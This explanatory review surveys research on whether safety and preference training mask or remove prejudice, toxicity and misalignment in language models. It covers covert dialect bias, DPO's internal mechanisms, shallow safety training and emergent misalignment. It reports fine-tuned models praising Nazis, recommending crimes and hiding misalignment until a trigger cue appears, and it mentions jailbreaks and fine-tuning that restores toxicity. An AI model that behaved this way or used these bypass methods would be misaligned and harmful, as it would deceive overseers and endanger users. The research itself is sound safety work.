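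| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death sentence, AAE | Death sentence, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| All models | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The researchers calculated these rates by comparing the probabilities of two words, such as "convicted" and "acquitted", after adjusting for how likely each was without a tweet. The rates therefore do not predict how often a chatbot would convict someone. The researchers did not let the models write their own verdicts, partly because some would have needed jailbreaking, or prompting designed to get around safety training. GPT-4 might well have refused a user who asked for a death sentence on the basis of a tweet. The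 difference between the dialects is still informative, because nothing in the tweets was relevant to guilt.

### What the human feedback comparison isolates

To examine the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 (davinci) with GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). They measured the favourability of each model's top five adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2. They also measured stereotype strength, which is how much more strongly a model associated Black people, or the dialect, with the 1933 stereotypes than with the other adjectives.

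| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability, asked openly | −0.221 | 1.047 |
| Favourability, from dialect | −1.146 | −1.029 |
| Stereotype strength, asked openly | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Stereotype strength, from dialect | 0.153 | 0.187 |

The Nature version prints the first figure without its minus sign, but the preprint's −0.221 fits the reported test statistic. With that value, the gap in favourability between open and hidden stereotypes grew from about 0.9 to 2.1, entirely because the open descriptions became more favourable.

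The paper's discussion goes further and states that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice. The rise from 0.153 to 0.187 was not statistically significant, so this comparison doesn't establish that covert prejudice increased or that it stayed the same. The averages come from nine prompts, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of nearly a fifth to a rise of about 60%.

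Hofmann and colleagues write that the comparison isolates the effect of human feedback, but the two models differ in other ways. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model trained on a mixture of text and code, and trained it on example answers. Any of these changes could have affected the adjectives it associated with speakers of the dialect. A cleaner experiment would compare the same model before and after preference training.

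In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO, and Llama 3 with two other methods. They mainly used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. None of the methods changed the overall pattern of hidden associations much, while open associations changed more.

The results for paired tweets support Hofmann and colleagues most clearly. After DPO, Llama 3's association scores for different traits all rose by similar amounts (0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.031), so the order of the traits hardly changed. The changes in open associations varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.232. With unpaired tweets, however, the changes in hidden associations varied nearly as much as those in open associations, with a standard deviation of 0.201.

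### Where the effect persists and where it has shrunk

Barnhart and colleagues only partly replicated the original stereotypes. Before preference training, Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standardised English. This is still unequal treatment, but without the uniformly negative associations that Hofmann and colleagues found in GPT-4.

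The effect may have shrunk in Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's own version, which had much more training than the researchers could carry out. On paired tweets, it came closest to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike. It also associated nearly all traits more with standardised English, which the researchers interpret as a new bias. Meta's training included more than preference training, so the cause of the change is uncertain.

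Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that the prejudice persisted in Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. They had the models rate the paired tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. The tweets in African American English got worse ratings, and the gap grew when a model rated both versions together, though not consistently in other versions of Llama. The models rated the tweets rather than their writers, so a low score for "sophisticated" may partly reflect informal writing.

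Naming the dialect made the ratings even worse. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' results, but the earlier study's test named a race, not a dialect. A model trained to avoid insulting Black people may still treat the name of a stigmatised dialect as a sign of poor writing.

Tests of newer models have mostly measured other things. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 refused more often when users said they were Black, but hardly ever when the request was in African American English. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to imitate the dialect produced stereotyped content and used a more positive tone than human writers. Both results suggest that the effects of safety training depend heavily on whether prejudice or identity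 is explicit, but neither shows how the leading models of late 2026 would judge a speaker of the dialect.

### Word associations in models that pass bias tests

Models can also pass tests of open prejudice and still make biased choices when a prompt names a group or uses a name associated with one. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus, three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, and Alpaca. On a standard test whose questions lacked the information needed to answer them, GPT-4 correctly declined to guess 98% of the time.

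Their word association test gives a model a list of words and asks it to write one of two group names after each. The score is

bias = share of group A's words that are stereotypical of A + share of group B's words that are stereotypical of B − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. In one example, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gives the maximum score of 1.

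In the decision test, a model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned them to different roles. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arab names for lower-status jobs. It also tended to choose Julia to lead a workshop on weddings and Ben to lead one on management. Across the eight models, each test found significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

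The decision bias was moderate on average. The paper's statistics imply that about 61% of the decisions went against the marginalised group, where 50% would be neutral. The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word association prompts. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time, so part of the effect depends on forcing the model to compare people.

Word associations also predicted GPT-4's decisions. When the bias score was one point higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, and the decision task used much the same words as the association test, so its first answer may have influenced its second. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the close match between the tasks may make them less realistic.

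#### Race or colour?

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after its safety and instruction training. Biased answers to explicit questions fell from 49.6% to 8.1%, but in word association tests the share of responses that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. These associations may partly reflect the ordinary symbolism of black and white as colours.

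The trained model's figure was 38.5%, below the 50% expected by chance, when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colours. It was 93.6%, almost the same as in the original test, when the prompt made clear that the words were colours. Measurements inside a smaller Llama 3 model also indicated that training had made it more likely to represent the ambiguous words as colours.

This makes GPT-4's perfect score weaker evidence of racial prejudice, but it cannot explain the hiring decisions, which used people's names. Sun and colleagues still count the colour associations as bias because readers could plausibly read them as racial. They suggest the trained model suppresses prejudice only when it represents the subject as race. In support of this, further training to make the smaller model treat the words as racial reduced its biased associations from 97.3% to 42.4%.

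### Does this show that training only masked the prejudice?

The argument from covert prejudice has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human feedback reduced the prejudice that models express openly about Black people.
2. It did not change how they judge people who use African American English.
3. Therefore it changed the expression of the models' prejudice but not the underlying disposition.

There is strong evidence that training reduces open prejudice, especially from Llama 3 70B, where Sun and colleagues could compare versions with the same pretraining. The evidence that training leaves judgements about dialect unchanged is more mixed. Hofmann and colleagues found no significant change, and Barnhart and colleagues found little change on paired tweets, but results from Llama 3 Instruct suggest that more extensive training can change these judgements.

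Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if open prejudice and prejudice about dialect come from the same disposition. They could be separate, since a person can respect an ethnic group and still look down on a way of speaking associated with it. Hofmann and colleagues themselves call the stereotypes about dialect "a fundamentally different kind of bias" from open racial stereotypes. If that is right, training may have removed the open prejudice and left the prejudice about dialect unchanged, rather than masking a single underlying prejudice.

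Barnhart and colleagues found some evidence that Llama 3.2 Vision, which accepts images, has separate dispositions toward dialect and race. It associated extreme traits with African American English when given only text, but with white people when given photographs. But when Sun and colleagues trained the smaller Llama 3 model to treat "black" and "white" as racial terms, both its hidden and its explicit bias fell, which suggests some shared cause. A more direct test would be to train a model only to treat the two dialects equally, then measure whether its open descriptions of Black people also improved.

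Another possibility is that nobody taught the models to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Hofmann and colleagues note that common human feedback datasets contain no examples of equal treatment. Annotators' preferences may even have taught the models to treat the speakers unequally. Haq and Saldías cite work by Mire and colleagues showing that reward models often score standardised English higher than African American English. Training can then pass on a prejudice that nobody intended to reward, as it can with annotators' biases in toxicity labelling.

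Barnhart and colleagues tried to fill this gap by translating about 75,000 of Anthropic's comparisons into African American English, but the hidden associations persisted. This was a weak test of the explanation, because the translated comparisons exposed the model to the dialect without rewarding equal treatment of its speakers. Kondapally and colleagues rewarded equal treatment directly by training Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the bias for several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement was inconsistent when the tweets were presented side by side.

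So missing examples explain part of the problem, and preference training may be able to change these judgements. But the original training may still have left the disposition intact outside the cases it covered. The side-by-side results suggest that the effects of even targeted training may not extend to a slightly different task.

The prompts might also measure whether a model has learned stereotypes rather than whether it tends to act on them. Predicting how text on the internet continues requires learning what prejudiced people write. For GPT-4, the researchers restricted the next word to a list of adjectives, so the model could not output an objection to the question. Its answer "suspicious" is therefore poor evidence that it would describe a user this way in conversation.

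However, knowledge of stereotypes alone does not explain why the models responded differently to the two kinds of prompt. The models had also learned plenty of open racism from the internet, and the open prompts had much the same form, yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 completed them with praise, so something made these models less likely to use one set of stereotypes than the other. The trial decisions also go beyond describing a stereotype, although the models had to choose between two words. An employer who ranked applicants by such probabilities could disadvantage speakers of African American English even if the model would never insult them in conversation.

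## What changes inside a model trained against toxic text

The evidence about dialect came from the words that models chose. Researchers with a model's weights can also examine how preference training changes the calculations behind those words. For toxicity, they have mostly studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The best-known finding is that DPO does not remove a model's ability to produce toxic text. Later studies have revised the explanation of how DPO works and complicated that finding.

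### How a network produces toxic words

For each token in a passage, a language model keeps a list of numbers that serves as its running internal state. In GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the list has 1,024 numbers. Each of the model's 24 layers adds to these numbers, and the model converts the final state into probabilities for the next token.

Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons, of which GPT-2 medium has 4,096 per layer. Each neuron has a fixed direction, which is also a list of 1,024 numbers, and an activity that depends on the current state:

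neuron's contribution = activity × direction

Some of these directions make swear words more likely when their neurons are highly active. When a neuron's activity is near zero, its direction remains in the weights but has almost no effect.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe to find these neurons. The probe was a single direction in the model's internal state that separates toxic from harmless text. They trained it on about 506,000 human-labelled online comments, and it correctly classified 94% of another 56,000. They then looked for neurons whose directions were close to the probe's. One neuron mostly promoted swear words, and another promoted words like "delusional" and "arrogant".

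A probe can detect something that merely accompanies toxicity, so the researchers also tested whether these directions affected the output. On 1,199 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen because they provoke very toxic text, GPT-2 medium had an average toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting one toxic neuron's direction from the final state lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

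### Bypassing the toxic neurons

Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the rejected one was its output when the probe steered it towards toxicity. Nobody compared the two, so the only human judgements involved were the labels on the comments used to build the probe. The model stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs.

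After training, the model's toxicity score fell to 0.208. Its most likely next word after "Holy", for example, changed from a swear word to "cow". The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. To measure how much the weights had changed, the researchers compared each part of the network before and after training by cosine similarity. This is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Every part scored above 0.99, including the toxic neurons.

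However, the toxic neurons had become less active because many small changes in earlier layers had together moved the internal state away from the region that activates them. Small changes can add up to a large one if they point in the same direction. Suppose 10,000 neurons each shift the state by 0.001. The total shift is 10 if they all point in the same direction, but only about 0.1 if the directions are random, because the shifts mostly cancel.

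Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO bypassed the toxic neurons instead of removing them because its penalty for moving away from the reference model favours small changes. They also reversed the change with a small alteration inside the trained network, which brought its toxicity back to 0.458 without making it worse at predicting ordinary text.

This reversal is better evidence than the similarity of the weights, because it shows that the toxic neurons still worked. A comparison with the same alteration to the original GPT-2 would make it more informative. If that model's toxicity had risen well above 0.453, DPO would still have been providing some protection in the altered DPO model.

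The experiment's design also favours its explanation, because the researchers used the same probe to generate the rejected continuations and to identify the toxic neurons. Training against text steered by the probe would naturally move the model away from the probe's direction. Training on ordinary human preferences might work differently.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

The toxic neurons became less active as toxicity fell, but this does not show how much of the fall their reduced activity caused. Yang and colleagues measured that contribution with activation patching in GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They set selected neurons in the original model to their average activity after DPO and changed nothing else. If those neurons explain the effect of DPO, the patched model should be about as non-toxic as the trained one.

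In Llama 3.1 8B, only seven neurons had directions that clearly promoted toxic words. DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, a fall of 0.255. Patching the seven neurons lowered it from 0.496 to 0.491, a fall of 0.005, so they accounted for about 2% of DPO's effect.

The researchers also tried a broader definition, which covered the 256 neurons in each model whose directions were closest to a toxicity probe. The scores below come from a different detector than the one Lee and colleagues used, so the GPT-2 figures are not comparable with theirs.

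| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | All four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |

The last column refers to a much larger set of neurons. They fall into four groups, depending on whether they point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activity is positive or slightly negative. DPO lowered the activity of neurons that point towards toxicity and raised that of neurons that point away. So DPO worked partly by promoting the opposite of toxicity, which Lee and colleagues' explanation had left out.

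Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. Patching could outperform DPO because it copied only the changes that reduced toxicity. DPO's changes to between 52% and 58% of each model's neurons reduced toxicity, while its changes to most of the others increased it.

This is good evidence that the effect of DPO extends far beyond a few toxic neurons. But the four groups explain less than they seem to, because together they contain every neuron whose change reduced toxicity according to the probe. That is more than half of all neurons, so one would expect copying those changes to make the model more polite. Yang and colleagues also found the groups hard to define in GPT-2 when they used several directions instead of one to represent toxicity.

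The small shares for toxic neurons also need careful interpretation, because patching measures what a set of neurons does by itself. In Llama, the four groups are almost equal in size, but when the researchers patched them one after another, toxicity fell by 0.008, 0.023, 0.074 and 0.113. The same change can evidently have a larger effect once others are in place, so the seven toxic neurons may contribute more than 2% when they act with the rest of the network.

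Attention heads are involved as well as neurons. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduced toxicity by adjusting a small set of them. Its method can calculate a separate correction for each input, on the grounds that toxic language varies too much for one direction to capture.

Yang and colleagues infer that DPO only thinly masks toxic abilities, and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring them back. When they adjusted the activity of 55% of Llama's neurons by just 1%, without any training, toxicity fell to 0.241, the same score as after DPO. But an effect that depends on thousands of neurons could survive damage to any few of them, so it is not necessarily fragile.

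### Training the internal representation

In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues accept that current methods mostly mask toxicity. Their alternative, REPO, uses the same kind of pairs as DPO but trains the model's internal state instead of the probabilities of its answers.

REPO adds a small classifier, called a discriminator, that reads the state after the last layer and guesses whether each token comes from a toxic or a harmless continuation. The discriminator learns to guess correctly while the model learns to make it fail. The model minimises

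α × (change in its predictions on harmless text) − (1 − α) × (discriminator's error)

where α sets the balance between preserving ordinary behaviour and erasing toxicity. The model calculates the next word from this final state. If its state in the middle of an insult looks the same as its state in the middle of a polite sentence, it should be no more likely to continue the insult.

The researchers compared REPO with DPO and three other methods. NPO lowers the probability of rejected answers, RMU pushes the internal state for unwanted text towards a random direction, and circuit breakers disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful text. The researchers then tried to bring the toxicity back. The table gives average toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts for DPO and REPO.

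| Condition | GPT-2 medium, DPO | GPT-2 medium, REPO | Gemma 2B, DPO | Gemma 2B, REPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After detoxification | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.215 |
| Further training on toxic text | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.257 |
| Further training on harmless text | 0.237 | 0.207 | 0.304 | 0.216 |
| Adversarial prompts | 0.660 | 0.208 | 0.269 | 0.217 |
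| Average internal shift cancelled | 0.315 | 0.308 | 0.248 | 0.217 |

REPO had the lowest score in every row, and its advantage was greatest against adversarial prompts. Those prompts made the GPT-2 model trained with DPO more toxic than the original but had almost no effect on the one trained with REPO. RMU often turned the model's replies to toxic prompts into gibberish.

The results do not show that REPO erased toxicity completely. When the researchers cancelled the average shift that training had caused in GPT-2's internal state, the REPO model's toxicity score rose by 0.102, slightly more than the DPO model's 0.091. Further training on toxic text raised the REPO model's score by 0.088 and the DPO model's by 0.133. On a second test, made from the same kind of pairs as the training data, the rises were nearly equal (0.053 and 0.056). The REPO model still scored lower on that test, almost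 entirely because it had started lower.

Training had little measured effect on the models' general performance. GPT-2 small's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 28.0 to 28.2, and Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge exam rose from 41.8% to 42.2%. GPT-2 small became much worse at predicting toxic text, with perplexity rising from 18 to 71. The researchers wanted this effect, but it could also make a model worse at recognising abuse, which a general knowledge exam would not detect.

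All the models had at most about two billion parameters, and none had already been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues explain that small models made detailed analysis feasible, and that artificial pairs kept differences in topic or length from interfering with the discriminator. They expect REPO to work on larger models, but this has yet to be shown. All their toxicity scores came from Perspective API, without human ratings.

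### What "not removed" means

Similar weights before and after training are weak evidence that a model still has a toxic disposition. In the REPO experiments, the weights of the neurons most aligned with toxicity had a cosine similarity very close to 1 before and after training with both REPO and DPO, even though REPO changed the network more overall and made toxicity harder to restore. A similarity of 0.99 therefore does not show whether training has masked an ability or largely disabled it.

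A model may also still represent toxicity internally without being inclined to produce toxic text. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma 3 1B with DPO and then trained new probes on the resulting model. When a text classifier had chosen the preferred answers, the share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11%. A new probe scored a random toxic reply higher than a random harmless one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

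When probes had chosen the preferred answers, toxicity fell a little less, to 14% or 15%, but the new probes were right 93% to 99% of the time. The training reduced toxic replies without hiding the signs of toxicity inside the network. The results are noisy, since the researchers ran each version only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts. They are still a reason not to treat a successful probe as proof of masking, because a model that has to recognise abuse to avoid it should contain some sign of that recognition that a probe can detect.

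There is much stronger evidence that recognising harm and producing it are separate abilities. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied models with up to 32 billion parameters that had already been through their developers' safety training. The researchers found weights that supported harmful answers but mattered relatively little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Doing this to 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion, greatly reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had prevented the model from refusing.

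The altered models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. The weights behind different kinds of harm overlapped. For example, disabling the weights identified using malware requests also reduced hate speech. Disabling weights also made the models worse at following instructions and led them to refuse some harmless requests, such as questions about personal finance.

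Orgad and colleagues also found that safety training had changed how the models were organised. In models that had not received it, they could not reduce harmful answers nearly as much without damaging general ability. To see when the ability to produce harmful answers became separate from general ability, they examined copies of OLMo 3 7B saved at successive stages of training. Before DPO, disabling the weights mainly made the model refuse more, and the reduction in harmful answers disappeared when it could not refuse. From the DPO stage onwards, disabling them also impaired the model's ability to produce harmful answers.

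In the safety-trained models, harmful answers came to depend on a smaller and more distinct set of weights. This is the best evidence against the view that preference training affects only the surface of a model. The effects of safety training are hard to distinguish from those of additional training in general, but a version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions, without explicit safety training, showed no such separation once refusal was disabled. However, the safety-trained models could still produce harmful answers when someone got around their refusals. Even after the researchers disabled the weights those answers depended on, further training on harmful examples largely restored the behaviour.

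These findings can be reconciled with those of Yang and colleagues, who describe a widely distributed mechanism rather than a concentrated one. Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights that harmful answers need, while Yang and colleagues looked for the neurons through which DPO discourages toxic words. Harmful answers could depend on relatively few weights even if training discourages them through many neurons. The studies also examined different behaviour, since Orgad and colleagues mostly measured useful help with harmful requests, not abusive language.

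### How far into an answer the training reaches

Another measure of depth is how much of an answer the training affects. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens. A model trained this way may almost always begin with a refusal, but have little to stop it from continuing a harmful answer that has already started.

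How far into an answer safety training has an effect depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains the model in stages. Across three models, staged training suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO over the first 128 tokens. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, it was 2.7 times as strong. The staged models were also better at resisting attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful answer.

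Models may continue to detect harm even when they do not act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took partly written answers and inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The model's internal state at these markers distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answers grew longer. The safety training failed in these cases because the model's detection of harm had too little influence on what it wrote next.

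In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) make the more sweeping claim that DPO teaches a model "how to behave, not what to believe". They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model and found that DPO moved its final internal state in nearly the same direction for every prompt. Subtracting the average shift made the model behave almost as it had before training.

In the mathematical part of their argument, DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of a preferred and a rejected word, and that gap depends on the model's internal state along one direction. But *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the direction depends on the two words, so the formula does not imply a single direction for all examples. For whole answers, the formula is exact only at the first word where the two answers differ.

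The REPO experiments are also evidence against a single direction as a general explanation. Cancelling the average shift reversed about 31% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium but less than 2% in Gemma 2B. Raina and colleagues used different models and training data, so both results may be correct for the models tested. They measured internal directions and behaviour, neither of which is a direct measure of what a model believes.

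*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on safety and evaluation, finds that the evidence from selected models is compatible with shallow safety training but does not establish that such training affects only style or leaves the core of a model's reasoning unchanged.

### How long the change lasts

Ji, Wang and colleagues found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that models given further training tend to drift back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. The tendency was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. They attribute the drift to the difference in dataset sizes. In their simplified mathematical model, new training disturbs what a network learned from a small dataset much more than what it learned from a large one, and preference data is tiny compared with pretraining data.

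Safety training can still offer some protection. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models in a setting they could exploit through harmful behaviour. Two models with about seven billion parameters and no safety training became much more harmful, while chat models of the same size changed little. The protection therefore came from the earlier training, not size, though the effect varied with the design of the setting. However, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that earlier safety training made no meaningful difference when GPT-4o learned from examples of incorrect answers.

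The difference may come from who writes the training examples. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model learns only from its own answers, so training cannot reward a harmful answer that the model never produces. Suppose preference training has cut the chance of a toxic reply from 10% to 0.55%, as in the earlier example. A sample of 1,000 replies would then contain five or six toxic ones for later reinforcement learning to reward, instead of about 100. The toxic tendency would therefore return more slowly, even if preference training had only masked it. This protection is lost when someone else supplies the harmful examples, because the model then trains on them however rarely it would write them itself.

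## The "toxic persona" found in GPT-4o

A polite model becomes toxic again if someone trains it on toxic text. More surprisingly, training on bad answers in one narrow subject can also make a model behave badly in subjects the training never covered. Betley and colleagues discovered this second effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. Researchers at OpenAI then traced it in GPT-4o to a handful of internal features and named the most influential one the "toxic persona".

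There is good evidence that GPT-4o learned to represent nasty characters in pretraining. There is much less evidence that safety training was what kept them hidden, though the name "toxic persona" suggests both.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code that the user had not asked for. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Training on secure answers to the same requests had no such effect. In the original tests, training on the same insecure code also had no such effect when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

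*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that the affected models can still refuse direct requests for harm while giving malicious answers to open-ended questions.

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o also wrote separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. They then asked each copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the replies and counted them as misaligned if they showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

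Training on each set of wrong answers produced misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. One copy, trained on bad car maintenance advice, suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. This test measures something different from toxicity, since a model can recommend robbing a bank politely.

### How OpenAI found the persona

GPT-4o's internal state is hard to interpret directly. The researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each state as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection:

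internal state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, or feature, and each a is its activity, which is zero for nearly all features at any moment. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features for GPT-4o's middle layer, which it learned from text used in GPT-4o's pretraining, without preset meanings. The researchers then worked out what the features meant by looking at the passages in which each was most active.

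The researchers ran the original GPT-4o and the misaligned copies on the same 44 questions and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen in the copies. A feature could become more active without causing the bad behaviour, so they tested the top 1,000 by steering. They added a multiple of each feature's direction to the model's internal state to amplify the feature, or subtracted one to suppress it. They looked for features that made the original GPT-4o misbehave when amplified and made the misaligned copies behave better when suppressed. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

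Of the ten features that stood out, the most powerful had ranked tenth for its rise in activity. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat logs, it was most active on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. When the researchers amplified it, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil villain. They therefore called it a persona, or a character with consistent traits, and described it as toxic because of the speech that activated it.

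No single feature accounted for all of GPT-4o's misbehaviour. Many of the nine features other than the toxic persona involved sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and scathing reviews. Amplifying the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas amplifying one of the sarcasm features made it give false answers.

A rise in the toxic persona's activity was a sensitive warning sign of misalignment. In the main comparison, it separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Activity was already noticeably higher when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers did not appear until the share of bad answers reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

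Further evidence for a change of character came from o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. After the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward it for bad answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT", whereas the original model's reasoning had often mentioned its role as ChatGPT.

OpenAI's later study *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that other features had become less active in the misaligned models. Restoring some of them made the models behave well again. Suppressing many of the same features in the original GPT-4o did little to make it misbehave, so losing part of the helpful character does not seem enough to produce a malicious one.

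### How quickly good behaviour returned

The researchers took the copy trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, with 0.5% of answers still misaligned.

The repair was less complete than these figures suggest. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour were still slightly above their original levels after 180 steps. The copy repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training in an unrelated subject may have mainly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, while leaving more of the tendency to write insecure code in place.

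Dubiński and colleagues tested whether misalignment remains after such repairs. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when they used a system prompt to make it format its answers as Python code, 0.41% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from an unaltered GPT-4o.

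Mixing good and bad examples worked much worse. With 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations, GPT-4o again looked well behaved on standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when given the coding instruction. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were harmful recipes, all for fish. The model behaved well when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

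This is one of the clearest demonstrations of masking in a language model, since the behaviour almost disappears from ordinary tests and returns when a cue from the training data appears. But the researchers had taught this model the bad behaviour themselves, so the result does not show that every well-behaved model has a hidden bad side.

### Replications

The basic effect also appears in other models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Other researchers have found emergent misalignment in Llama and Gemma models.

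Training on bad advice does not always make a model broadly misaligned. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six small models on data that was half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one, trained on risky financial advice, became significantly misaligned, with 18% of its answers misaligned. The other five may still be misaligned, because the fish experiment showed that a test without the right cue can miss misalignment.

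The effect also varies from question to question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests the outcome depends partly on associations the model already had.

### One model, many characters

The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, offers an explanation that predates these experiments. It compares a model trained to predict text to the laws of physics, which govern everything a person does without sharing the person's goals. Similarly, a model can produce the words of a character with goals without having those goals itself, and it can just as easily produce the words of that character's enemy. Janus chose the term "simulator" because it describes something that role-plays without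 implying that there is someone playing the role.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply this idea to chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is probably careless or malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a careless or malicious person in general.

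The strictest version of this view treats training as evidence about which character is speaking:

new odds of a malicious character = old odds × (probability of the answer from a malicious character / probability from a helpful one)

Suppose the odds that the answers come from a malicious character start at 1 to 99, and such a character is twice as likely as a benign one to give each bad answer. After ten bad answers, the odds have risen 1,024-fold, which makes the probability about 91%. A little training can therefore have a very broad effect.

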